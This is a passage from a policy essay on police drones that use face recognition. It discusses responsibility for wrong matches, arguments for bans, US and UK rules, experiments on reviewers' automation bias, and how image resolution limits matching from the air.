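Another reply is that designers can prevent responsibility gaps. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains that the phrase is meant to pick out the kind of control that avoids these gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define that control. They wrote mainly about weapons but intended the theory for other systems too, such as self-driving cars.

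They first argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and options needed to control the outcome. They then set two conditions that a system must meet.

The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons people have for acting or holding back. The test is how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It seemed to work perfectly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

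The same kind of question works for the man in the red shirt:

- If he were the wanted man's brother, would the patrol still set off?
- If a court had cancelled the warrant yesterday, would the flag still appear?
- If the warrant concerned an unpaid fine and not a stabbing, would officers approach him any differently?

In São Paulo, uncleared warrants sometimes led to a flag. No system will pass every such test, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable standard of reliability. Because the reviewer counts as part of the system, she can make up for some of what the software misses. She might notice that the brother has a different jaw, but not that a court has cancelled the warrant.

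The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system did can always be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. The idea resembles Aristotle's point that a drunk man is to blame for his earlier choice to get drunk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to groups. For example, a pilot should check that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors. If he did his part, they may be responsible for a crash. Designers must also build systems that users can check.

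Suppose a steep camera angle caused the wrong match. If the maker knew that steep angles made the scores unreliable and did not disclose this, the maker is responsible. If the manual warned about them and the commander kept the drone overhead anyway, the commander is responsible. If the commander told reviewers to reject such pictures and one of them confirmed the match regardless, that reviewer is responsible. If nobody had tested steep angles, the people who approved the purchase and the flight without asking about such tests are responsible.

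This method is useful, but it has two weaknesses when a police force applies it to itself. Tracing requires only "at least one" person, so a careless or cynical force could name the reviewer and stop there, which would create a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object that it is unfair to hold someone responsible who lacked the relevant control, but the force itself would judge how much control the reviewer had. Tracking does not specify whose reasons the system should follow. A commander who wants arrests and a judge who wants up-to-date warrants may prefer different watchlists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that a system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose. For example, a force might have excellent control over drones that it uses to intimidate peaceful protesters.

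### Decisions above the reviewer

Both conditions point to choices that someone made before the flag appeared. The table groups five of these choices by who can make them.

| Decision | The agency's part | The maker's part |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Chooses whom to include and how often to refresh the list | Decides how the software loads entries and whether it can show their age |
| Threshold | Sets the value for each operation | Often supplies the default |
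| Staffing | Hires and trains reviewers, and sets their hours | Has little say beyond any training it offers |
| Screen design | Accepts the design, rejects it or asks for changes | Decides what the reviewer sees and how easily she can say no |
| Drones per operator | Decides how many aircraft each person handles, within aviation rules | Decides how many aircraft its control software can handle |

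Staffing is almost entirely the agency's decision. The watchlist is mostly its decision too, although courts own some of the records. The threshold is the decision that both sides are most likely to disown, because an agency that keeps the default can say the maker chose it, and the maker can say the agency was free to change it. The agency's excuse is weaker, because it knows the size of the crowd and the length of the watchlist.

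The maker mainly controls the screen design, which may be the cheapest thing to improve. Green points to experiments in which people did better when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's answer. When the software flags a face, the reviewer could first compare the two photographs without seeing the score and say whether they show the same person. She would still know that the software had flagged something, so the effect might be smaller. The maker would have to build that screen, and a police force would probably have to ask for it.

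Makers can also make decisions that resemble public policy. McNabb reports that Flock plans to cut the standard period for keeping plate-reader data from 30 days to seven, though police can preserve data connected with an active case as evidence. Flock will also require a criminal case for every search. The shorter period protects ordinary drivers, but a driver who complains two weeks after a wrong stop may find that the image that led to it has been deleted. Critics argue that law and public policy, not the vendor, should set such limits. For drones, McNabb wants each agency to settle its rules on access, retention and auditing before the first flight.

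If a wrong stop leads to a claim for damages, the contract between the agency and the maker may determine which of them pays. That will depend on what accuracy the maker promised and under what conditions, what checks the agency promised to carry out, and whether either agreed to cover the other's losses. A force buying software for drones would want the accuracy promise to hold at the height and angle at which its drones will fly.

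A contract clause requiring a person to confirm every match may protect the public, but it can also protect the maker, which could then treat any wrong stop as the agency's failure to check, much as the companies did in Detroit. Whatever its terms, the contract does not change what the maker or the agency morally owes the man in the red shirt, who did not sign it.

### Can an institution really carry the blame?

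Critics of this view worry that blame will be divided among so many people in an institution that nobody is held accountable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands", and, as Elish recounts, one of her examples was the Therac-25. The technicians escaped blame, but so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell which of them were responsible. In a drone programme, each party can similarly blame another, since the commander used the maker's default threshold, the maker relied on the force to test it, and the purchasing department bought what the commander asked for.

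Public approval could make this worse, because a police chief can say after a scandal that the city council voted for the system. Green's written report partly addresses this problem. If the report misled the council, whoever wrote it is accountable, and if it was candid about the errors, voters can take the matter up with the council. A force could go further and have the commander sign a record of each operation's threshold and the number of wrong flags he expects. This keeps the idea of one named decision-maker but gives the role to someone with the power to change the outcome.

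The other worry is that blaming institutions excuses careless people. Green would still hold front-line staff accountable, but he says their accountability should be "tempered" by whether the agency should have been using the algorithm at all, and whether people could reasonably be expected to do the checking asked of them. That rule would largely excuse a reviewer who had ten seconds and two blurred pictures, but it would do little to excuse the detective who sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest in Maryland, if the ACLU's account is right.

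Green is less convincing when he blames the chief and the companies more than the investigators in Detroit, as if there were a fixed amount of blame to share out. Buying a system that is usually wrong and arresting a man without investigating properly are separate failures, so the chief can be fully to blame for the first and the detective for the second.

An agency could check whether a mistake was the reviewer's or its own by showing the same two pictures to ten of her colleagues, on the same screen and with the same time limit. If eight of them also confirm the match, disciplining her will not prevent the next wrong stop, and the agency should change the screen, the time limit or the threshold. If none of them confirms it, the agency has reason to ask her why she did. The test needs the original pictures, however, and a force with a 24-hour deletion rule like that of British Transport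 Police may no longer have them.

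## The view that automated identification from drones should be banned

Some critics would ban police from identifying people from drones at all, however careful the reviewer or well run the agency. Clearing old warrants, training reviewers and raising the match threshold are all meant to stop police from acting on wrong matches, but these critics object to correct matches too. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, makes EFF's case for banning police face recognition "whether it is fully accurate or not". Most of these critics write about face recognition from any camera, and drones give them further reasons for a ban.

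### When the match is right

Suppose the street festival is a protest march, and the police have put people they photographed at last year's march on the watchlist. The software flags the man in the red shirt, and the reviewer carefully and correctly confirms the match. Nobody has made a mistake, but the police now have a record that he marched two years in a row. A better reviewer would only make that record more reliable. A correct match from a drone over a mosque or an abortion clinic could reveal a worshipper's religion or a patient's treatment.

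INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, argues in *Policing FRT* that perfectly accurate software would increase the danger to rights, because people could no longer expect to be anonymous in public. It cites *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 for a man who had protested peacefully and alone on the Moscow metro. The police had very probably used facial recognition to trace him, and they had identified him correctly.

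Even if every match is correct, the number of marchers police can identify depends on the watchlist. A list of people wanted for serious crimes wouldn't reveal the names of marchers who aren't on it, but police could name a large share of the adults in the street by comparing the same video with a database of driving-licence photographs. Supporters of a ban don't trust the police to use only the narrower list, and marchers can't see which one is in use.

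The fear that people will stay away from protests is plausible but hard to measure. INCLO cites qualitative research from Uganda and Zimbabwe, which can't show how many Londoners would stay away from a protest. There is better evidence that police use facial recognition around protests. Amnesty International's *Lawsuit Reveals NYPD Surveillance Abuses* (2025) describes records of both surveillance of protesters and frequent use of facial recognition in New York. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026) reports that police first used live facial recognition at a London protest on 16 May 2026. Two days earlier, in the campaign group's *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026), Jake Hurfurt had objected that "a biometric identity check cannot become a prerequisite for free speech". All of this concerns images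 from the ground or from unspecified cameras.

### What a drone adds

Unlike a fixed camera, a drone can follow a person down a street that has no cameras and on to their front door, so one correct match can reveal where they live and whom they visit. In CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026), Katie Inman, a lawyer who used to work for the US aviation regulator, points out that the Supreme Court's rulings on aerial surveillance concerned crewed aircraft. Drones can fly much lower, hover, track people and record heat.

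Supporters of a ban can point to Sonoma County, California, where officials began flying drones in 2019 to enforce local property codes. ACLU investigators found hundreds of warrantless searches over private yards, homes and windows. The county settled the ACLU's lawsuit in September 2026 and agreed to get a warrant or consent before inspecting homes this way. CalMatters mentions no face matching in the case, but officials flying a drone over someone's back yard hardly need it, because they can usually get a name from the address.

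Small drones could not follow anyone for long in 2020, when New America's *Can a Police Drone Recognize Your Face?* reported battery lives of 16 to 35 minutes. Police now launch drones from rooftop docks, and Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* describes models that can follow a single vehicle across a city.

A drone may discourage protest even if it cannot recognise anyone. Jake Laperruque, then at the Project on Government Oversight, told New America that the mere possibility of being identified could deter people. If he is right, a ban on face matching would reassure only marchers who know about it and trust it. Some critics would therefore keep all drones away from protests.

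British police may also keep footage of a public order event for up to six years, even if they were not targeting anyone in it, according to Statewatch's *UK police footage of protests can be held for decades*. Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi, a European digital-rights network, argues in TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest* that searching footage later threatens rights as much as live matching does. She has a point about exposure, since police can identify the same marchers from a search a month later. A later search gives the reviewer more time to catch a wrong match, but Detroit police still wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search of recorded images.

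Supporters of a ban share Green's worry that having a human reviewer makes automated identification look acceptable. Guariglia adds that officers often skip the check, citing a Washington Post investigation that found officers arresting the software's most likely match without first investigating. Biometric Update describes how a drone programme can begin with searches for missing people and later expand to crowd monitoring and routine patrols. Such expansion is a real risk, but it would be hard to prove that the promise of a reviewer caused it, because cheaper drones and outside funding also encourage it.

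### Bans and near-bans

The European Union partly bans live biometric identification by police, and several American states and cities have rules written for drones. Most of these rules leave some face matching legal.

The Vermont General Assembly's *Law enforcement use of drones* took effect in October 2016 and is still in force after the 2026 legislative session. It requires police to have a warrant, or a court-recognised exception, to use a drone to investigate crime. They may not use facial recognition or any other biometric matching on data about anyone except the target of the surveillance. If they fly in an emergency, they must get a warrant within 48 hours of starting. If the court refuses, they must stop and destroy what they gathered.

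Vermont's exception for the target seems to let police match the face of someone they already have in view and may lawfully watch, but not scan a crowd. To pick one person out of a crowd, the software has to make a template of every face it can see, and nearly all of those faces belong to other people. Police may fly drones without a warrant for search and rescue, but the limit on matching still applies. They may also watch a peaceful protest for public safety if they don't gather or keep data. Vermont has a separate moratorium on police facial recognition in general, to which lawmakers added an exception in 2021 for child sexual exploitation cases, according to MultiState's *Vermont AI Policy Overview*.

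Illinois comes closer to a full ban. The state's drone law, in a section titled *Use of facial recognition* (Illinois General Assembly), prohibits police from using facial recognition on board a drone during a flight. Police may run the drone's images through such software afterwards only in two cases. The first is a high risk of a terrorist attack, backed by intelligence that the US Secretary of Homeland Security has found credible. The second is a reasonable suspicion that swift action is needed, which Evans (2023), in *Illinois Bans Drones From Using Facial Recognition*, summarises as preventing loss of life.

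The Illinois General Assembly added this section through its *Drones as First Responders Act*, which relaxed earlier limits on police drones but did not allow face matching. According to the Illinois Attorney General, police also may not fly drones solely to watch activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest.

Portland, Oregon, has a shorter rule with no exceptions. Under the Portland Police Bureau's *Police Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Program*, current in early 2026, the bureau's drones "will not be used in conjunction with any type of facial recognition technology". The bureau also rules out using them for crowd control unless lives are at risk. The same policies cover two rooftop drones that it began testing in September 2025. The face-matching rule appears to come from the bureau's own procedures, so the bureau could probably change it more easily than Illinois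 police could change a statute.

Small differences in a ban's wording can change what it covers. The *Unmanned Aerial System (Drone)* policy of Forest Grove, another Oregon city, prohibits facial recognition "during drone operations," so an officer who searched the recording the next morning could argue that the operation was over. Even a clear ban works only if police obey it. According to an April 2026 headline in the ACLU's *News & Commentary about Surveillance Technologies*, New Orleans police were still using live face recognition despite a city law.

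### What West Midlands Police discussed

At least one British force has discussed identifying protesters from the air. Wilding and Dathan (2026), in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Times, quote records of a West Midlands Police ethics committee meeting. The "next steps" discussed for facial recognition included "the use of drones" when maintaining public order.

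The committee also discussed operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer picks out a face and searches police databases for it. When asked how much evidence this would require at a protest, an officer answered, "policing purpose and a reasonable belief that the group will cause disruption". Under that test, officers who expected a group to cause disruption could identify people in it who had done nothing themselves.

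The force's actions have been more limited. It told the journalists that it had started running images from officers' body-worn cameras through facial recognition "in real time". Wilding and Dathan report no flight in which the force identified anyone from a drone. Raising an idea with an ethics committee is also far short of buying the equipment, and is what a force would do if it wanted outside criticism before deciding.

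### The case against a ban

Police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Metropolitan Police say it has helped officers find and arrest more than 2,000 people since the start of 2024, including people wanted for rape and child abuse. Without it, some of them would probably have stayed free for longer, and supporters of a ban ought to admit this drawback.

The figure can't show how much would be lost under a ban. Officers would have found some of the 2,000 anyway, perhaps by knocking on their doors, and the force gives no estimate of how many. It calls them "dangerous offenders", but the figure counts arrests, not convictions. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical report by a London Assembly member, finds that the arrests are mainly for theft, not violent crime. The arrests also came from ground cameras,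 so they are not evidence that drones would do as well.

The Met also reports a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in Croydon, where it tested fixed cameras. It gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so it's hard to know how much of the fall the cameras caused.

Police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. That is one arrest for about every 18,800 scans. Supporters and abolitionists could accept these figures and still disagree about the scanning. Supporters would say a scan barely affects a passer-by if the software finds no match and deletes the template at once, while abolitionists would say that police checked thousands of people without any reason to suspect them.

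The Met reports that about 80 per cent of Londoners support live facial recognition and that 87 per cent support sending drones to emergency calls to gather evidence or information. Neither result shows that Londoners support facial recognition from drones.

Searches for missing people are a more sympathetic example, and Biometric Update accepts that drones can save lives in this work. But finding a lost walker on a hillside at night requires only detection, because anyone the thermal camera picks up there is probably the person in trouble. A ban on face matching would still allow those flights. The ban would matter more in the search for a missing child at a festival, where many children are in view and the police have a photograph. Garbett says London's live facial recognition isn't used to find missing people, so the Met's arrest figures aren't evidence that face matching helps in such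 searches.

### A warrant for each use

Minnesota restricts facial recognition on police drones but does not ban it. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, in force as of May 2026, police may not deploy a drone with facial recognition unless a warrant expressly authorises it. They can fly a drone without a warrant to look for a missing person, but they still need a warrant to match faces. They must delete the data within seven days unless it is part of an active criminal investigation. Anyone harmed by a violation of the law can sue the agency, and courts may not admit illegally collected information as evidence against the person it concerns.

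Requiring a warrant meets some of the abolitionists' objections. A detective has to persuade a judge that there is good reason to look for a particular man, and the application leaves a record of who asked. A judge would be unlikely to approve a search for everyone who marched in a protest last year. But a warrant can't prevent the software from flagging the man's brother by mistake, and finding the man in a crowd still means scanning everyone else in it, which Vermont's rule seems to forbid.

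Minnesota's wording may also leave a gap. Police could argue that a rule against deploying a drone "with" facial recognition doesn't cover running the drone's video through separate software two days later. Illinois closed that gap by covering any information the drone gathers.

At a San Francisco police commission meeting in October 2026, people asked for a warrant rule, but the commissioners advanced the drone policy without one. The draft policy prohibits random "general surveillance", but Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, had warned that the policy's limits were so vague that it could bring in general surveillance anyway.

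Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, opposes a separate legal framework for each new technology and wants general principles with strong oversight. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, asked in response why the force was expanding its use of the technology before such legislation existed. A good law could answer Liberty's complaint about timing, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to automated identification even when the match is correct.

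### Where the three views disagree

Evidence can't decide how much anonymity a marcher deserves. But the three views also depend on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

- **Do reviewers catch wrong matches?** The less often a careful reviewer can spot one, the more the agency that relied on her has to answer for.
- **Do remote operators hold the decision?** A person miles away may decide whether officers stop someone, or may only pass on an alert that the patrol treats as an order.
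- **What does the law require?** If the law can make the human check a real one, the case for a ban rests more heavily on the harm from correct matches.
- **Who has answered in court?** Supporters of personal or institutional accountability both need to show that somebody explains the mistake, takes the blame or pays.
- **Do safeguards hold at the border?** A check that works for a city police force may fail where agents have wider powers and the person they stop has fewer ways to complain.

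## Can a human reviewer catch a wrong match?

Almost anyone can match two photographs of a friend's face, but strangers' faces are harder to match. The average person gets 20 to 30 per cent of pairs wrong even in good laboratory conditions, according to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. A person reviewing a drone's flags has a further difficulty, because the software has already labelled the two faces a match.

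Several experiments measured how a computer's answer affects people's judgment. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) and *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) tested people in person in Maryland. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) and Hua's team used volunteers recruited online. All of them tested members of the public, not police reviewers, and none of the photographs came from a drone.

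| Experiment | People and task | Machine's accuracy | When the machine's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | 376 volunteers (343 in the analysis) rated 12 difficult pairs on paper, with no time limit | None to report, because the researchers assigned the answers | People called different faces the same 25% of the time if the label said "same person", and 19% with no label |
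| Barragan and colleagues | 150 people, then 497 others, rated 12 pairs on a tablet, some with a mask drawn over one face | Right half the time, because the answers were random | People accepted 33% of false matches with masks and 21% without |
| Mueller and colleagues | 54 people, then 56 others, judged 160 pairs, of which 16 showed different people | 100% on these pairs | The machine made no errors |
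| Hua and colleagues | 129 people judged 78 pairs, which they saw for 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 92.3% | Accuracy fell by 44%, 45% and 31% at the three viewing times once people saw the machine's answer |

### What a label does to a reviewer

In the 2020 Maryland experiment, each pair of faces was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the other half, so any difference in their answers came from the label. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers answered "same" 25 per cent of the time if the label said "same person" and 17 per cent if it said "different people". They accepted true matches 72 per cent of the time with the "same person" label and 66 per cent with the "different people" label.

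There are two possible reasons. The label might distract people from the faces, or it might change how much resemblance they require before they say "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two with a pair of measures:

- Sensitivity = z(true matches accepted) − z(false matches accepted)
- Criterion = −½ × [z(true matches accepted) + z(false matches accepted)]

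Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion works like the software's threshold, so a person with a lower criterion needs less resemblance to call a pair a match.

Howard and colleagues found that volunteers' sensitivity was 1.24 when the faces were labelled "same person" and 1.38 when they were labelled "different people", a difference that could be due to chance. Their criterion, which reflects how much resemblance they needed to call two faces a match, was 0.05 with the "same person" label and 0.27 with the "different people" label. The volunteers apparently studied the faces just as well in both cases but needed less resemblance when they believed somebody had already found a match. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder would probably not correct this.

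This is fairly mild automation bias, since most volunteers rejected most false matches whatever the label said. But a good system would not make these false matches. Barragan and colleagues, who used a very similar set of faces, point out that modern commercial software would not have wrongly matched any of their pairs. The pairs it does wrongly match are likely to show two people who really look alike, and a reviewer may find them much harder to tell apart.

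### Hidden faces and warnings

The computer's labels influenced people more when the lower half of one face was covered. With masks, people accepted 33 per cent of false matches labelled "same person" and 13 per cent of those labelled "different people", a gap of 20 percentage points. Without masks, the gap was five points (21 and 16 per cent). Yet people who saw masked faces were, on average, exactly as confident as those who saw whole ones, so they apparently didn't notice that they were relying more on the computer.

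Like a mask, a steep camera angle or a blurred picture leaves less of the face to compare, though the effects may differ. If people react to all three in the same way, reviewers will rely most on the software when it has the worst pictures to work from.

In their second study, Barragan and colleagues told one group that the computer was right 65 per cent of the time and another that it was right 95 per cent of the time, though it was still right only half the time. All the pairs had masks. The gap between the two labels shrank to five points for the first group and 11 for the second. The team recommends making reviewers aware that software makes errors.

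The warning looks less useful for police, though. When a pair was labelled "same person", people still accepted 29 per cent of false matches when told the lower accuracy and 32 per cent when told the higher one, compared with 33 per cent in the first study. The gap shrank mainly because people became more willing to override the label "different people". A police reviewer rarely sees that label, because the software sends her only the faces it flags as matches. A warning is easy to give and worth giving, but these figures offer little reason to expect reviewers to catch many more false matches.

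### When almost every flag is right

In laboratory tests, usually half the pairs are false matches, but police reviewers see far fewer. In the Western Australian trial, 9 of 292 alerts were wrong, and the Metropolitan Police counted 10 wrong alerts among 2,077. People get worse at noticing errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, cited by Mueller and colleagues, people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. Other researchers have seen the same effect in professionals.

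Mueller's team also made one pair in ten a mismatch, and used the real output of a face-recognition system. One group saw the system's similarity score, while the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system's help made both groups more accurate by about the same amount, but nobody reached the 100 per cent accuracy they could have had by copying it.

The groups made different mistakes. People who saw only the system's answer became more likely to say "match", starting within the first 40 pairs, and their confidence rose equally for every pair. People who saw the score stayed cautious when it was close to the threshold, where a system is most likely to be wrong. That is a good reason to show reviewers the score, at least once they have formed their own view. The system made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show how many errors a reviewer would catch.

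The rarity of true matches also makes a careful reviewer look bad. Suppose a reviewer handled Western Australia's 292 alerts as the Maryland volunteers handled unmasked pairs labelled "same person", accepting 82 per cent of true matches and 21 per cent of false ones.

- Of the 9 wrong flags, she would reject about 7.
- Of the 283 right flags, she would reject about 51.

Seven of every eight rejections would be mistakes. A supervisor who saw this record would probably tell the reviewer to reject fewer flags, which would let more wrong ones through. A real reviewer beside a police van should make fewer needless rejections because she can look at the man himself, whereas someone in a distant control room has only the pictures.

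### Two seconds, or ten

Hua's volunteers looked at each pair of faces until it disappeared from the screen, then gave an answer. Next, they saw the system's answer and could change their own, but without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

Hua's volunteers were right on 65.3 per cent of pairs on their own and 78.9 per cent after seeing the system's answer. The improvement was greatest for pairs they had seen for only two seconds. But a volunteer who always copied the system would have scored 92.3 per cent. As in Mueller's experiments, the volunteers sometimes overruled the system when it was right. They also followed many of its wrong answers.

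The system gave each person six wrong answers, two at each viewing time. Half were false matches, and half were pairs of the same person that it called different people. The falls of 44, 45 and 31 per cent are relative to how well people did on those same pairs before they saw the wrong answer. Volunteers were shown a wrong answer 774 times, and in 138 of those cases they abandoned a correct judgment. These figures imply that they were right on roughly 44 per cent of these pairs before seeing the system's answer and about 27 per cent afterwards.

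Those results are very poor, but the pairs were unusually hard because Hua and colleagues chose the ones whose scores were closest to a real system's threshold. The pairs therefore resemble real errors fairly well, but are a poor guide to face matching in general.

The experiment doesn't establish that more time would protect people from the machine's mistakes. The fall was smaller at ten seconds, but the difference between the viewing times was not statistically significant, and two errors at each time are too few to show whether time matters. An earlier version with an easier test found no significant effect of time pressure on how much the system helped. Longer viewing did improve people's own judgment, which is enough reason to allow it.

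Green suggests that people should reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. All of Hua's volunteers did that, and many of them then gave up a correct answer. They switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 per cent of cases where they had been guessing, and in under 7 per cent where they had been "definitely" sure. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the system's answer first, so a preliminary decision may still help. But it would protect the man in the red shirt better if it affected the outcome. A force could rule, for instance, that a flag fails unless the reviewer's first, unaided answer was "same". That rule would lose some correct matches, because the volunteers also used the system to correct 1,513 of their own mistakes.

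### Would police do better than volunteers?

Experience with identity checks does not seem to help much by itself. Mueller and colleagues list studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better on average than untrained people. One study found that German passport officers did better than novices, but those who had been in the job longer did worse. This might mean that initial training helps but its effect wears off.

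Forensic facial examiners and "super-recognisers" are reliably better. Examiners compare faces for a living and may give evidence about it, while super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability. But examiners normally work in very different conditions from a drone reviewer. Howard and colleagues note that they may have weeks or months for a case. In a study that Hua and colleagues cite, examiners too did worse when researchers cut their viewing time from 30 seconds to two.

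Poor pictures also make experts much less accurate, so a force that gives an examiner bad images loses most of the benefit of her skill. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Norell and others in which 17 forensic experts and 50 students compared studio photographs with surveillance images. The experts were right on 94 to 99 per cent of pairs with the best surveillance images and on 45 to 54 per cent with the worst.

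An officer who has taken a short course is probably closer to the volunteers than to the examiners. The officer might do better than the volunteers, who risked nothing if they were wrong and could not look up a warrant or ask the man his name. But the officer might also do worse, because the volunteers had nothing else to do and, as in any trial of reviewers, knew it was a test. The experiments are good evidence that a machine's answer will bias a police reviewer towards agreeing with it. They don't measure what percentage of wrong flags the police miss, so the volunteers' figures can't be used as an estimate of that.

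### How much of a face a drone sees

Whether a reviewer or the software can do anything with a drone's picture depends first on how many pixels the face covers. The width of the scene is:

Scene width = 2 × distance × tan(half the field of view)

Suppose the camera takes images 3,840 pixels wide (the usual "4K" format) and is 60 metres from the man in the red shirt. His face is 16 centimetres wide.

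- With a wide, 60-degree view, the scene is 2 × 60 × tan 30° = 69 metres across. Each metre gets 55 pixels, so his face is about 9 pixels wide.
- Zoomed in to 5 degrees, the scene is 2 × 60 × tan 2.5° = 5.2 metres across. Each metre gets 733 pixels, so his face is about 117 pixels wide.

The 60 metres is the distance from the camera to the face, so a drone flying lower but off to one side may be just as far away. The calculation also gives the best case, because vibration, video compression and a downward angle all remove detail, and the pixel count doesn't account for that loss.

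A single camera therefore can't watch a crowd and capture usable images of faces at the same time. The wide view covers the whole street but shows faces in too little detail to match, while the zoomed view covers a strip only about one car length wide. A person or tracking software has to choose whom to zoom in on before face matching can begin. That choice helps determine who comes under suspicion, and it happens before the reviewer sees anything.

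Researchers usually measure the size of a face in an image by the number of pixels between the pupils. An adult's pupils are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so the 9-pixel face has between three and four pixels between them and the 117-pixel face has about 46. American forensic guidance that Merino and colleagues quote says face-recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels. At 60 metres, even the zoomed camera falls short of that, and it would have to come within about 43 metres or zoom in further to reach 64.

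### People and software on small faces

Merino's team tested how small a face can get before people can no longer match it. A hundred untrained students and university staff compared 320 pairs of police photographs. One photograph in each pair was sharp. The team had shrunk the other and enlarged it again so that it looked like a face photographed from a distance. Each pair stayed on screen for up to 15 seconds. The team then ran the same pairs through a face-recognition program.

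| Pixels between the pupils | People, all pairs | People, pairs of different people | Software, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% right | 68.2% right | 96.9% right |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 26.6% |

At five pixels, the people scored worse than a coin toss, probably in part because they could answer "unsure", which was never correct. The wide-angle face in the example above has fewer than five pixels.

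Ten pixels may be the most worrying level for human oversight, because the software was right 95 per cent of the time while people were right about half the time and felt nearly as certain as they had with much larger faces. A reviewer can't usefully check a machine that gets far more out of the picture than she does. Her agreement adds nothing, and she is probably wrong when she disagrees. An honest reviewer would say she can't tell, and a force ought to treat that answer as a rejection of the match. It could also set a minimum face size below which the software raises no flag.

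The software's scores warrant some caution because the original photographs were well lit and taken from the front, and shrinking them on a computer doesn't add the shake, haze or steep angles of real drone video.

### Software on real drone video

The best public test of those conditions comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a research programme of the American intelligence community. Its teams filmed volunteers from up to a kilometre away, from raised platforms and from drones as high as 400 metres, and compared the video with good indoor pictures of the same people.

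In *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?*, Zhang and Günther (2024) ran one face-recognition network on these videos and on an easier set from ground surveillance cameras. They set the threshold so that the software would wrongly match one in every 1,000 pairs of different people and counted how many true matches it found.

| Where the video came from | True matches found |
|---|---|
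| Ground surveillance cameras, close | 100% |
| Ground surveillance cameras, far | 95.3% |
| BRIAR, close range | 44.5% |
| BRIAR, under 300 metres | 36.8% |
| BRIAR, over 300 metres | 33.8% |
| BRIAR, drones | 13.5% |

All the BRIAR clips in the table come from the programme's harder set, which is why the results are poor even at close range. Results were much worse for drones than for cameras more than 300 metres away, so distance alone can't explain the drone results. The networks were trained mostly on pictures taken at about eye level, few of which show a face from above.

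Zhang and Günther used only one face from each video. Newer systems combine many frames and do better. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) describe FarSight, a system they built that also uses a person's walk and body shape. They tested it on the harder BRIAR set, which mixes drone video with other long-range video. They used a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of people not on the list. With visible faces, the system missed 57.1 per cent of listed people when it used the face alone and 44.9 per cent when it added walk and body shape. Where the face was hidden or too small, even the full system missed 69.3 per cent.

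The American standards institute, NIST, ran its own test on BRIAR video in 2025. Liu and colleagues report that FarSight missed 32 per cent of listed people and two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent, again while falsely flagging 1 per cent of people not on the list.

A false-flag rate of 1 per cent is far too high for scanning a crowd. If 60,000 people passed the camera at the street festival, the software would wrongly flag about 600 of them. FarSight's face matching would find about nine of the 20 wanted people, so fewer than two flags in a hundred would be right. A reviewer who missed 40 per cent of the false matches would send officers after about 240 innocent people. A force would have to set a much stricter threshold, which would make the software miss even more of the wanted people.

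Older results were worse still. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ten years of research, describes a network that recognised 99 per cent of faces in a standard set of ground photographs. On drone video, its accuracy was 17 per cent for people who cooperated and 5 per cent for people filmed covertly. Part of the problem was finding the face in the frame. When researchers cropped the faces carefully, the best method's accuracy on the same video rose from 24 to 61 per cent for people who cooperated and from 4 to 46 per cent for the others.

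The field is clearly improving, and a low drone will do much better than these averages when the person looks up. But the Metropolitan Police's rate of one false alert per 330,000 faces came from cameras on the ground, and it would be a mistake to expect drones to come close to it.

### Number plates from the air

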